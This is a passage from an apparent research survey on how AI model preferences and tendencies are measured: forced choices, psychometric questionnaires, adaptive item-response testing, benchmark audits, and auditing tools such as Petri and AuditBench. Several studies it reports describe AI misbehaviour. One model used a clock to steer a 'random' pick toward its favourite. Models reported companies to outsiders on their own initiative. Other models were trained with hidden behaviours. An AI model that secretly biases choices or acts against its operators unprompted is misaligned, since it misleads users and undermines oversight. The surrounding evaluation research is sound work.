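Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, offered 20 models pairs of tasks and made them start on the one they picked. In one experiment, the options were a shorter and a longer version of the same task. The models usually chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative tasks of equal output length, such as inventing metaphors. In another experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. Questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome scored 310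 Elo points lower than otherwise similar questions, which means they would lose about 86% of comparisons with them.

The study also compares forced choices with free behaviour. Wang and colleagues told the models to write whatever they liked, then had a model invent 20 questions that would lead to similar texts. When they mixed these with 180 real questions from Quora, nearly every model preferred the invented ones, often by hundreds of Elo points. The models' forced choices therefore seem to agree with what they write when free.

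However, a model wrote those 20 questions and people wrote the other 180. The models in this study also generally preferred well-written questions, so they may have been choosing questions for their style as well as their subject. Machine-written questions on other subjects would be a useful control.

It is also unclear whether a model gives anything up by doing a task. A person who has to give up time or money for a choice has a reason to choose carefully, but the same may not be true of a model that has to sort 40 words instead of 20. These experiments also measured which task a model picked, not how well it did the work.

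### Does a preferred outcome improve the work?

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models work better for outcomes they prefer. They first repeated the forced-choice procedure of Mazeika and colleagues on seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. The outcomes came from four domains: government policies, saving the lives of people of various religions, saving the lives of people of various nationalities, and saving the lives of animals of various species.

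Zhou and Ackerman's scales were good measurements by the usual standards for forced choices. They fitted a separate Thurstone scale for each model in each domain, 28 in total, and required each one to predict at least 85% of the choices on a held-out 5% of the pairs. All 28 passed, with accuracies from 88.9% to 100% and an average of 94.4%. Saving more members of the same group also almost always scored higher than saving fewer.

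The models then wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese into English. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. In each matched pair, one outcome came from the top third of the model's own scale and the other from the bottom third.

Each combination of model, task and domain had 75 pairs, for a total of 8,400 (7 × 4 × 4 × 75). Three judge models compared the two entries in each pair in both orders, without seeing the promised outcomes, and the majority decided the result. They judged 54% of the pairs to be ties. In the remaining 3,865, the entry written for the preferred outcome won about half the time.

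Zhou and Ackerman also ran three comparisons to check that the method could detect a change in quality. The table gives the win rate of the entry named first, excluding ties.

| Difference between the two prompts | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome, or dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7% to 53.6% |
| Added plea for maximum effort, or no plea | 76.8% | 71.8% to 81.8% |
| "World-class" writer, or "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1% to 65.7% |
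| Harmful outcome, or no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7% to 45.3% |

The plea for effort reliably improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, while the preferred outcome did so in none of them. The models were therefore able to write better, and the judges were able to detect the improvement.

The judges tended to favour longer texts, and the plea made the reports on technical failures about 66 words longer, so the judges may partly have rewarded length. But the promised outcome barely changed the texts. In the three tasks for which Zhou and Ackerman give word counts, it changed the average length by less than five words.

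The win rate did not rise reliably with the size of the gap between the two outcomes, which suggests that the lack of effect was not due to the gaps being too small. Letting the models reason before writing their essays made no difference either.

### What the null result rules out

The result is good evidence against a large effect on the quality of these kinds of writing. If each tie counts as half a win, the preferred outcome's share is only about 50.6%.

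But a preference can exist without affecting effort. Developers train models to do good work for whoever asks, which may leave little room for a model to try harder because it likes the prize. A model can still respond to a plea for effort, because that only requires following an instruction. A model may also doubt that the sponsor is real. Harmful outcomes lowered the quality of the work even though their sponsors were just as fictional, which is evidence against this explanation. But training may have taught the models to react to harmful requests whether or not they believe them.

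The comparison is also limited because only the differences between Thurstone scores are meaningful, so a low score doesn't show that the model treats an outcome as bad. In three of the four domains, even the less preferred outcome saves a life, so the model is choosing between a larger and a smaller good. The policy domain is a harder test, because several models ranked a national ban on abortion and a wider death penalty near the bottom. Even in that domain, larger score gaps did not significantly raise the win rate.

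Zhou and Ackerman conclude that preferences found in this way, including apparently misaligned ones, are "not necessarily a safety concern". That conclusion goes beyond the evidence when a model decides who gets something. A model that ranks applications for aid, for example, could favour one nationality without writing any better or worse. The study also left out the leading models because of their cost.

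### Where preferences do affect behaviour

Evidence from advice and decisions is less reassuring. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) compared models' preferences among entities with their later behaviour. According to Zhou and Ackerman's summary, the preferences matched the models' donation advice and refusal patterns, but the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. The difference makes sense if preferences mainly influence what a model recommends.

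In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) found a strong link between models' ratings and their choices in a task where preferences should have had no influence. They had models rate 100 weekend activities from 0 to 100. In new conversations, a user asked the model to settle a disagreement between friends by picking one of two activities at random. GPT-5.5's ratings correlated at 0.82 with how often it picked each activity.

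Giving GPT-5.5 a clock as a source of randomness reduced the correlation to 0.53. The model often looked at the time before deciding how to turn it into a choice, which let it pick the activity it had rated higher. With a tool that flipped a coin, the correlation fell to 0.14. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no bias at their highest reasoning setting, so the link depends on the model and its settings.

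The model may rate an activity highly because it thinks the activity is good for the user, in which case picking it reflects helpfulness rather than the model's own preference. Betley and colleagues collected separate ratings of what would be good for the user and found that the preference ratings usually explained the model's picks better, but the two sets of ratings were too similar to rule out helpfulness as the explanation. Picking one of two activities is also much more like a forced-choice test than writing an essay is.

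In an exploratory experiment, the same researchers found that models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. This seems to conflict with Zhou and Ackerman's result. An exploratory finding deserves less weight than 8,400 controlled comparisons, but preferences may also affect how persistently an agent works on a task without affecting how well a model writes an essay.

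Preferences can even differ between two kinds of choice. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares one-off questions about dividing benefits with strategic games, in which the result also depends on what another player does. It reports that models gave more weight to their partner's payoff and to the environment in the questions than in the games. Every model seemed to give the environment a lot of weight in the questions and much less in the games.

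Some of the disagreement between formats may come from forcing a model to answer when it has no preference. *Mind the Gap* (2026) examines this by having models compare abstract values, such as honesty and loyalty, either with a forced choice or with "Equal Preference" and "Depends" as extra options. The researchers rank the values using only the decisive answers, then compare this ranking with the values that the models favour in concrete dilemmas.

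### Questionnaires written for people

A model's score on a personality questionnaire may be repeatable and still lack the meaning it has in people. A person's conscientiousness score is informative partly because it helps predict conduct, such as job performance. Ye and colleagues use the term "construct equivalence" for the question of whether a trait means the same thing in a model as in a person.

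In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave nine models seven questionnaires on personality, morality and social attitudes. Each model completed them five times in Chinese and five times in English. A classifier trained on four of the runs identified the model behind the fifth about 84% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. When trained on one language and tested on the other, the best classifiers were right 73% to 78% of the time.

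The models had trouble applying some of the questions to themselves. They gave no valid answer 35.6% of the time on one questionnaire's extraversion items, but less than 3.4% of the time on items about dominance or sadistic impulses. The results also hide some reluctance, because the researchers asked each question up to five times and kept the first valid answer. A model that refused four times and then chose "agree" was recorded the same way as one that agreed immediately.

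Shao and colleagues attribute the models' generally kind and self-controlled answers to training, and call the validity of the questionnaires for models "provisional". Their evidence of stability over time is limited because the five runs all took place within about a week in April 2026. Some scores changed in June, when they used a second version of the instructions, but either the new wording or updates to the models could have caused this.

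Studies that compare such scores with behaviour have mostly found that the scores predict it poorly. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) reports that models' stable self-described traits did not consistently predict what they did in behavioural tasks. This could be because the questionnaire and the tasks were poorly matched, since even in people a broad trait may not predict behaviour in one narrow task well.

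*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) closes much of that gap by building each scenario from a statement in the questionnaire. Across 25 models and four traits, the questionnaire scores still predicted behaviour poorly. Even the ranking of models was often wrong, so the model that described itself as highest on a trait was not necessarily the one that showed it most.

When a questionnaire does seem to predict behaviour, the order of testing may be responsible. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) distinguishes two reasons why a model's answers and behaviour might agree. A stable feature of the model may shape both, or the model may act in line with answers that are still in the conversation. Researchers can tell these apart by running the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations, as Betley and colleagues did with their ratings and random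 picks.

### Comparing models and versions

Forced choices can still be useful to researchers who make no claim about how a model behaves outside the test. Every model gets the same options, and the scoring needs no judge model. If a new version of a model answers the same test differently, something about it has probably changed, even if nobody yet knows how the change will affect users. Shao and colleagues propose using questionnaire profiles this way, to compare models and track them over time.

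This defence is reasonable, but it supports only claims about the test. A result such as "the new version chose the more cautious option 12 percentage points more often" doesn't establish that the new version acts more cautiously outside the test. A change in the refusal rate or the position effect could also produce this difference, even if the model's preferences stayed the same.

Researchers who compare versions should therefore report both for each version, counting refusals on the first attempt. They can also turn a sample of the items into ordinary requests and give these to both versions. If the test measures caution, for example, they might ask each version to draft an investment plan for someone with modest savings, then have judges rate the risk of each plan without knowing which version wrote it. If the new version made more cautious forced choices and its plans are also less risky,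 that is some evidence that the difference extends beyond the test.

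## Adaptive tests that locate a model on a scale

Most of the tests described so far give every model the same items. Many of those items reveal little, because a strong model always gets the easy ones right and a weak model gets the hard ones wrong. An adaptive test uses earlier responses to select the next item, so most trials fall near the point where the model's behaviour changes. The researcher already knows where each available item falls on a scale, unlike in the open-ended search by an auditor model that the next section covers.

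### Graded stimuli and the psychometric function

The simplest scale is a physical one, such as brightness. Psychophysicists present a stimulus at several intensities and record how often people detect it at each. The curve relating detection rate to intensity is called a psychometric function, and the threshold is the intensity at which the curve reaches a chosen level, often 50%.

Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, applied this method to models that accept images as well as text. They filtered random noise to produce patterns of different fineness and varied the contrast in 160 steps, from zero to 0.8. At each step they showed a model ten different images and asked a yes-or-no question such as "Is there a pattern in the image?" They then fitted a Weibull curve to the answers:

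P(yes at contrast *c*) = 1 − e^−(*c*/*α*)^*β*

Here *α* sets where the curve lies along the contrast axis and *β* sets how steeply it rises. Sensitivity is 1 divided by the 50% threshold, so a model with a threshold of 0.02 has a sensitivity of 50.

Humans are most sensitive to patterns of medium fineness. Across the eight open models in the main comparison, the correlation with the human curve ranged from 0.31 to 0.86, and no model matched both the curve's shape and its height. The researchers also asked the question in 25 wordings. Some models, especially those in the InternVL 2.5 family, often changed their answers with the wording even though the images were comparable, so a threshold measured with one wording may not hold for another.

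Part of this may be a change in bias. The Weibull curve starts at zero, so it assumes that the model never answers yes to a blank image. A wording that makes the model more inclined to say yes would therefore lower the threshold without improving the model's vision. Showing two images and asking which one has the pattern would remove this problem, as the section on forced choices explains. Guessing would then be right half the time, so researchers would usually set the threshold at 75% correct.

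The method also takes many trials. With 160 contrasts, ten images and 25 wordings, each level of fineness requires 40,000 trials per model, many of them at contrasts where the answer rarely varies.

### The staircase

A staircase finds a threshold with far fewer trials by moving the stimulus up or down after each response. The two-down-one-up version works like this:

1. Start at a level where the model nearly always answers correctly.
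2. After two correct answers in a row, make the next stimulus one step harder.
3. After any wrong answer, make it one step easier.
4. Stop after a set number of reversals, which are changes of direction. Ignore the first few and average the levels at the rest.

Suppose a test starts at a contrast of 0.40 and moves in steps of 0.05. The model answers correctly twice at 0.40 and twice at 0.35, which brings the contrast down to 0.30. It makes a mistake there, so the contrast goes back to 0.35. Two more correct answers lower it to 0.30, and another mistake raises it again. If this continues, the average contrast at the reversals will be about 0.325.

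The rule settles near the level where the model is right 70.7% of the time. If *p* is the chance of a correct answer, the test next moves to harder stimuli with probability *p*² and to easier ones with probability 1 − *p*². These probabilities are equal when *p*² = 0.5, which gives *p* = 0.707. A rule that needs only one correct answer settles at 50%, which is useless when the model can score 50% by guessing. Requiring three correct answers in a row gives 79.4%.

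Staircases appear to be rare or absent in published research on language models. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues used fixed contrast levels. This may be partly because a staircase must run one trial at a time, while a researcher using fixed levels can send thousands of requests at once. Fixed levels also show the whole curve, including any place where a stronger stimulus makes the model do worse. A staircase assumes that this does not happen. A staircase also needs a new image or question on each trial, because a model at temperature zero may keep giving the same answer to an identical stimulus.

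The method would suit some of the questions in earlier sections, such as GPT-4o's choice between a sum of money and a car. A researcher could lower the sum each time the model takes the money and raise it each time the model takes the car, using one staircase for each order of the options. Each staircase would settle at the sum where the model chooses the money and the car equally often, and the difference between the two sums would measure the position effect in dollars.

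### Item response theory

Exam questions have no contrast setting, so researchers have to estimate how hard each one is from the responses of many test takers. Item response theory does this by placing items and test takers on the same scale. Its two-parameter model is

P(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−*a*(*θ* − *b*))

The test taker's ability is *θ*. The item's difficulty, *b*, is the ability at which a test taker has a 50% chance of answering correctly. Its discrimination, *a*, sets how sharply that chance rises with ability. When *a* is 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula with the item as the test taker's opponent. Researchers usually set the scale so that a reference group's abilities have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

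The formula also determines how much each item helps to locate a test taker. This quantity is the Fisher information:

information = *a*² × P × (1 − P)

The standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. A standard error of 0.3 therefore requires total information of 1 ÷ 0.3², or 11.1. The table shows how many items of each kind this takes for a model with an ability of 1.0.

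| Item | Chance of a correct answer | Information | Items needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty 1, discrimination 1 | 50% | 0.25 | 45 |
| Difficulty 1.5, discrimination 2 | 27% | 0.79 | 15 |
| Difficulty −2, discrimination 1 | 95% | 0.045 | 246 |

The second item is more informative than the first because it discriminates better, even though its difficulty is further from the model's ability. For a model with an ability of −1, the first item would be about four times as informative as the second. The best item therefore depends on the ability that the test is meant to measure.

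An adaptive test starts with a rough estimate of the model's ability, usually 0, and picks the unused item that gives the most information at that estimate. After the model answers, the program updates the estimate and its standard error and picks the next item the same way. The test stops when the standard error falls below a target or the number of items reaches a limit.

A common way to update the estimate is to start with a bell curve of plausible abilities. After each answer, the program multiplies the height of the curve at each ability by the probability that a model of that ability would have given that answer, and uses the mean of the resulting curve as the new estimate. Early answers move the estimate more than later ones do.

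Items with more than two possible scores could shorten such tests further. *CalibratedRubric* (2026), which applies item response theory to free-text replies, notes that an item with five ordered grades can carry up to four times the total information of one scored right or wrong. The paper has not tested this theoretical limit.

### Calibrating an item bank

Before an adaptive test can be run, a large group of test takers has to answer the items so that a program can estimate each item's difficulty and discrimination. This step, called calibration, produces an item bank.

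*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) reports that the precision of calibration depends mainly on the number of distinct test takers. A model asked the same question ten times gives a less noisy result but still counts as one test taker. Often only tens or hundreds of models have answered all the items, compared with the thousands of people who take a human exam.

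Takayama and Shimizu propose recording the probability each model gives to the correct option, to get more information from each model. In their simulations, adding models with recorded probabilities improved the item estimates more efficiently than adding models with only right or wrong answers. But many providers don't return these probabilities, and a model that reasons before it answers has no single probability to record.

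They also combined MMLU results from two public leaderboards and found that ability estimates shifted systematically between them. The leaderboards use different procedures, so an estimate depends on the prompt and the scoring method as well as the model. An adaptive test should therefore use the same procedure that produced its item bank.

### Savings compared with a random subset

*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes ATLAS, an adaptive test that draws on five public benchmarks and the results of more than 3,000 AI models. ATLAS gives each item a third parameter for the chance that a weak model answers correctly anyway, which matters for multiple-choice questions. At each step it picks at random from the five most informative items, to avoid relying too heavily on a few items. Each test has between 30 and 500 items.

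Li and colleagues report that ATLAS uses up to 90% fewer items than the full benchmarks. A random sample of 100 items is also much shorter than a full benchmark, so it is a more useful comparison for ATLAS than the benchmark itself. The table gives each method's average error relative to the full item bank, with ATLAS set to a target standard error of 0.1.

| Benchmark | Items, ATLAS | Ability error, ATLAS | Ability error, 100 random items | Accuracy error, ATLAS | Accuracy error, 100 random items |
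|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 70 | 0.155 | 0.167 | 4.8 points | 4.9 points |
| TruthfulQA | 48 | 0.064 | 0.103 | 2.3 points | 2.1 points |
| HellaSwag | 41 | 0.157 | 0.240 | 2.0 points | 2.4 points |

ATLAS estimated ability more precisely with fewer items, though the improvement was clear on only two of the three benchmarks. It was hardly better at estimating the percentage of questions a model would get right, so the benefit for someone who only wants that percentage is a shorter test. With a looser target, ATLAS used 30 to 37 items and was still about as accurate as 100 random ones.

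The tests were sometimes less precise than stated. If errors follow a normal distribution with a standard error of 0.1, their average size should be about 0.08. The average error on TruthfulQA was close to this, but on WinoGrande and HellaSwag it was about twice as large. The standard error used in the stopping rule accounts for chance in the answers, but not for errors in the item estimates or in the statistical model of how items behave.

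Li and colleagues found that ranking models by ability rather than plain accuracy gave more consistent results between related benchmarks, which may be another advantage of ability scores. Between high-school and college chemistry questions, the rank correlation was 0.904 using ability and 0.439 using accuracy.

Two models with the same accuracy can also get different ability scores. In one example, both models answered 83.3% of the WinoGrande questions correctly, but one received an ability of 1.2 and the other 0.6. The first did better on the harder questions, which also discriminated better. In the two-parameter model, when two models answer the same questions, the difference between their ability estimates depends only on the total discrimination of the questions each got right.

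*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) separates the effect of this kind of scoring from the effect of choosing items adaptively. The researchers calibrated six benchmarks on 102 models and used them to follow six other models through training. They compared accuracy on random items, ability estimated from random items, and ability estimated from adaptively chosen items. To measure validity, they used a model's score on one benchmark to predict its rank on another that tests the same ability. The table gives the average error in predicted rank and how much scores fluctuated between successive stages of training.

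| Method | Rank error, 10 items | Rank error, 100 items | Fluctuation, 10 items | Fluctuation, 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, random items | 20.0 | 16.9 | 29.0 | 19.8 |
| Ability, random items | 14.1 | 10.6 | 18.2 | 17.8 |
| Ability, adaptive items | 10.1 | 8.7 | 10.7 | 6.1 |

With 100 items, the scoring accounted for most of the improvement in rank error, and the choice of items for most of the reduction in fluctuation. A researcher who can't run an adaptive test could therefore still reduce rank error considerably by scoring a random sample with item response theory. With 500 items, the adaptive choice barely improved rank error but still cut fluctuation by more than half.

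Hofmann and colleagues mostly used tests of fixed length. When they instead ended one test once its estimate reached a set precision, it took about 20 items early in training and more than 80 midway through. A fixed length would have wasted items early on or been too imprecise midway.

### A medical test calibrated on students

*Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used a bank of 2,815 multiple-choice questions from a Chinese national exam for medical students. The calibration data came from more than 40,000 students. The questions are not public, so models are less likely to have seen them in training.

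The researchers gave 38 models the full bank and an adaptive test that stopped when the standard error of the ability estimate reached 0.3. The adaptive test used 37 questions on average, 1.3% of the bank, and cut average testing time from almost seven hours to about eight minutes. Its ability estimates correlated at 0.988 with those from the full bank. For 34 of the models, the adaptive estimates also correlated at about 0.83 with scores on open-ended medical questions, which suggests the test measures more than skill at multiple choice.

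The adaptive test's advantage over random questions was again smaller. In simulations, reaching a standard error of 0.316 took 58 adaptive questions or 89 random ones. With the real models, the typical error was 0.150 for the adaptive test and 0.174 for random tests of the same length. This gap understates the benefit of adaptive testing, because Zheng and colleagues averaged 100 random tests per model, which removes most of the variation caused by which questions were picked. Even after averaging, the random tests placed the strongest models too low.

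The adaptive test ranked all 38 models in exactly the same order as the full bank, which is hard to accept without a repeat. Zheng and colleagues attribute the match to clear gaps between groups of models, but 12 of the 37 pairs of adjacent models in their ranking differ by 0.01 or less on the full bank. With a standard error near 0.3, the test should put such pairs in the wrong order about half the time.

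### Where the scale breaks down

An item's calibrated difficulty can become outdated as new models learn different things or see the item in training. Li and colleagues calibrated a set of science questions on 2,998 models released before May 2024 and tested 322 later ones. The average error in estimated ability was 0.126, compared with 0.084 when they split the models into calibration and test groups at random. Withholding an entire family of models from calibration raised the error only to 0.091. Today's leading models are much stronger than any in that study, so the error for them may well be larger.

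A single *θ* cannot describe a model that is good at algebra and poor at geometry. An adaptive test makes this worse if the most informative items are all algebra, so test designers often require a balance of topics. *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions* (2026) instead uses a statistical model with several abilities. But Hofmann and colleagues got worse results with several abilities than with a single ability per benchmark, possibly because 102 models are too few to estimate so many quantities.

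**Dependence between items.** The formula for the standard error assumes that, once we know a model's ability, its result on one item doesn't help predict its result on another. Questions about the same passage often violate this assumption. If items came in pairs so alike that a model always got both right or both wrong, the true standard error would be about 0.42 when the test reported 0.3. Yen's *Q*₃ statistic can detect this dependence by measuring whether two items' results still correlate after accounting for ability. *CalibratedRubric* recommends this check, but it had not yet been run on the paper's own items. Zheng and colleagues found no large correlations of this kind in the students' answers, but AI models' mistakes may be correlated in different ways.

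Strong models may do worse than weak ones on a mislabelled item, where the answer key is wrong. Such items usually discriminate poorly, so an adaptive test tends to avoid them. On MMLU, Hofmann and colleagues found an average of 0.01 known errors per 100-item adaptive test, compared with 0.75 per random sample of 100 items.

**Models beyond the hardest item.** The hardest question in the medical bank has a difficulty of 1.44, and 14 of the 38 models scored above that on the full bank. OpenAI's o1, with an ability of 2.25, needed 73 questions to reach the target precision, while GPT-3.5 Turbo, at 0.25, needed only 23. Adding harder questions to the bank would shorten the test for models like o1.

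The last two problems can combine. Hofmann and colleagues point out that every item that no calibration model answered correctly gets the same maximum difficulty, and that the test will quickly give these items to a stronger new model. The calibration models probably failed some of them because the answer key is wrong, so the strongest models may be given more faulty items than the average of 0.01 suggests.

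### What an audit of the items can detect

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used the same statistics to check the items themselves. They collected the answers of 114 models to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Their formula adds a ceiling, *d*, which is the chance that an arbitrarily strong model agrees with the answer key:

P(agrees with key) = *c* + (*d* − *c*) ÷ (1 + e^−*a*(*θ* − *b*))

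Here *c* is the chance that a very weak model agrees with the key. Land and Bikel fitted each item twice, once with *d* set to 1 and once with *d* set to 0. They flagged the item if the second version fitted better, because that means agreement with the key falls as ability rises.

This flagged 874 items. GPT-5.4, which was given several strong models' opinions, judged about 81% of them to be mislabelled or to have no single best answer, compared with 3% of the other items. Among the 200 most suspicious, leaving aside those with no single best answer, it judged 95% to be mislabelled. The flags also depend on strong models' opinions, so the flags and GPT-5.4's verdicts can share the same mistakes.

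The audit therefore detects mislabelled and ambiguous items well. It also gives some evidence that the items measure more than one ability, because reward models, which developers use to score other models' replies during training, did better on items about people's preferences between replies than on factual questions. But the audit assumes that responses are independent and doesn't test for dependence between items. Related models may also make the same errors. Land and Bikel removed models whose answers nearly matched another's, but the remaining 114 still amount to fewer than 114 independent test takers.

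The method can't reliably distinguish items that are too hard from mislabelled ones. If weak models guess and strong ones all choose the same tempting wrong answer, the responses look like those to a mislabelled item. Land and Bikel therefore recommend that a person review each flagged item before anyone changes the answer key. The audit also can't address old calibration, although maintainers can rerun it as new models' answers come in.

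The flagged items can also help detect problems in how a model was trained. One reward model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with the suspect labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. It may have seen the benchmark's labels in training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to such benchmarks, but it isn't possible to tell which from the responses.

### Can the same method measure a tendency?

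For an ability, a more difficult item is one that takes more ability to answer. Difficulty needs a different meaning for a tendency, which can be too strong or too weak. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues replace the single difficulty with a band that has a lower and an upper limit:

P(success) = *A* × *σ*(*a*(*θ* − *b*_lower)) × *σ*(*a*(*b*_upper − *θ*))

Here *θ* is the strength of the tendency, *σ*(*x*) is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−*x*), and *A* raises the peak of the curve to 1. The chance of success is highest in the middle of the band and falls to about 50% at each limit. If either limit goes to infinity, the formula becomes the ordinary two-parameter model.

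One of their items offers $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 or a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so the 50% chance of $30 is best. A model that is too cautious takes the certain $10, and a reckless one takes the 1% chance of $500. If the test records only success or failure, a failure doesn't show whether the model's tendency to take risks is too strong or too weak. An adaptive test would need to record which wrong option the model chose to pick a useful next item.

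Romero-Alvarado and colleagues wrote a description of each level from −3 to +3 and had GPT-4.1 assign a band to each item, rather than estimating the bands from many models' responses. They then prompted models from six families to shift a tendency, for example to be more or less risk-averse, and could measure how far it moved. Estimates from one set of tasks predicted behaviour on others, and combining tendencies with abilities gave better predictions than using either alone. A model told to be cautious may be more consistent than one whose caution comes from training, so the method could work less well on tendencies that weren't prompted.

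The bands are also uncertain. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* extends the method to 28 tendencies and 8,376 items. GPT-4o wrote each item to separate two neighbouring levels, and GPT-5.1 judged the item's band without seeing the intended one. The judged band matched the intended band exactly for only 30.5% of the items, and both limits were within one level for 83.2%. An error of one level is serious because each item is supposed to tell neighbouring levels apart. The battery does not yet include an estimate of any AI system's tendencies.

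Neither study measures sycophancy. For that tendency, difficulty could naturally be defined as how strongly a prompt invites agreement with the user. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, adoption rates were lowest for simple facts and highest for personal choices. The two rates are 5.5 units apart in log-odds, so the questions could cover a wide range of difficulty.

But a single scale would not fit the models. Under the two-parameter model, a more sycophantic AI model is more likely to give in on every item that discriminates in the usual direction. Yang and colleagues found instead that which AI model was more sycophantic depended on the kind of question. A researcher would need a separate scale for each kind of question, or a statistical model that includes several tendencies.

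A position on a scale is also different from a rate. Adaptive tests select items that the model has a fair chance of getting wrong, so the share of correct answers depends on which items are selected. Qwen2.5-72B answered 73% of the full medical bank correctly but 56% of its adaptive test. Li and colleagues could convert ability back into accuracy because they knew the difficulty of every item in the benchmark. To convert a sycophancy score into how often users encounter sycophancy, a researcher would need to know where a representative sample of real requests falls on the scale.

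For now, a staircase on one kind of question seems more practical than a general sycophancy scale. Yang and colleagues' logic puzzles already have a suitable measure, the number of clues needed to contradict the user's false claim. The researcher could raise that number by one each time the model resists and lower it by one each time the model gives in, using a new puzzle on every trial. The test would settle at the number of clues where the model gives in half the time. That number would also depend on how well the model solves puzzles, so the researcher would have to give it the same puzzles without pressure from a user.

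## Searching for prompts that bring out a behaviour

An adaptive test picks from items whose difficulty researchers have already measured. When nobody knows which prompts bring out a behaviour, the researcher has to search for them. Researchers now usually do this with an auditor model, a language model that writes prompts and adjusts them based on what the tested model does.

A search keeps the prompts that produce the behaviour. It can show that the behaviour occurs and under what conditions, but the number of prompts it finds depends heavily on how long it ran and how skilled the auditor was. In a sample, prompts are included regardless of how the model responds, so the share that produce the behaviour estimates its prevalence.

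### Sentences that make two models disagree

Researchers used computers to search for informative stimuli before auditor models existed. *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (Golan, Siegelman and colleagues, 2022) compared nine language models to find which best matched people's judgments of which sentences are likely. The researchers first paired eight-word sentences from Reddit at random and asked people which one they would be more likely to come across. The models mostly rated the same sentence in each pair as more likely, so they did not differ significantly in how well they matched people's answers.

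The researchers then searched for "controversial" pairs, where one model gave a high probability only to the first sentence and another model only to the second. In one pair, GPT-2 favoured "Where is Vernon Roche when you need him" and a model called ELECTRA favoured "Rust is generally caused by salt and sand". All ten people who saw the pair chose the sentence about rust. Across many such pairs, GPT-2 still predicted people's choices better than every other model except RoBERTa. When the researchers also changed sentences word by word to make the models disagree more, the weakest models matched people's choices far less than half the time.

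The weak models did about as well as GPT-2 on random pairs, so those low scores do not mean that they are usually wrong. The comparison is still fair in one important respect, because people's answers could not affect which pairs were chosen. The search used only the models' probabilities, and people judged the pairs afterwards.

### How Petri works

Petri is an open-source program that searches by holding conversations. Anthropic released it in October 2025. According to Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, the company transferred it to that nonprofit in May 2026, when version 3.0 came out. An audit involves three models: the auditor, the target (the model under test) and the judge. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the program's documentation, describes these steps:

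1. The researcher writes a seed instruction, often a single paragraph, that describes a situation and what to test. Petri also comes with more than 170 seeds.
2. The auditor works out the details. It writes the target's system prompt, plays the user and makes up any tools and the results they return.
3. The auditor and target converse for up to 30 turns by default. If the target resists, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try something else.
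4. The judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on up to 38 built-in dimensions, such as unprompted sycophancy, and cites the messages that support each score.

Petri produces a set of transcripts with scores and reasons for the scores. Anthropic's original write-up, *Petri* (2025), advises researchers to use the scores to find the most interesting transcripts and then read them. It describes the program as "not primarily built to be a benchmark".

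A search can suggest hypotheses for controlled tests, as it did in Anthropic's study of whistleblowing. In some audits, models working inside fictional companies reported wrongdoing to outsiders without being asked. The researchers read the transcripts, listed four features that might explain this and varied each one in controlled tests. Models were much more likely to blow the whistle when they worked autonomously than when they had a user to report to, and less likely when the company's leaders seemed uninvolved in the wrongdoing. Dramatic remarks about hiding things from regulators had a measurable effect on only two of the models. Some models also reported a company for dumping clean water into the ocean, though less often than they reported real wrongdoing.

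### How reliable is a Petri audit?

In Anthropic's preliminary experiments, when a judge scored the same transcripts twice, the two sets of scores typically correlated at 0.75 to 0.85, so a single score is fairly noisy. As a judge, GPT-5 rated three OpenAI models as less misaligned than other judges did, but it agreed more closely with those judges about other companies' models.

Auditors make mistakes too. Gemini 2.5 Pro confused itself with the target about 10% of the time and made at least one malformed tool call in about 30% of transcripts. These figures are for models from 2025, so researchers using newer ones should measure the error rates of those models.

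None of this shows how often a search misses a behaviour that is there. To find out, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. An investigator agent then questioned each model and guessed its behaviour ten times. One of the ten guesses was right in 35.5% of runs when the agent could only chat with the model, and in 30.9% when it could also read Petri transcripts.

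The transcripts helped with some behaviours. The agent identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs with the transcripts and 17 without them. But it identified a behaviour related to animal welfare in only 37 runs with them, compared with 60 without. The study used Petri's first version and its default seeds, many of which concern sabotage, so seeds aimed at the hidden behaviours might have done better. Even so, failing to find a behaviour through a search is only weak evidence that the model doesn't have it.

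### From finding a behaviour to counting it

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), released two months after Petri, measures a single behaviour. The researcher describes the behaviour, and a model writes many scenarios that might bring it out. An auditor runs these scenarios with the target, and a judge scores the conversations. The results include how often the behaviour appeared and how severe it was. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* is a newer version that runs on Petri's auditor and target.

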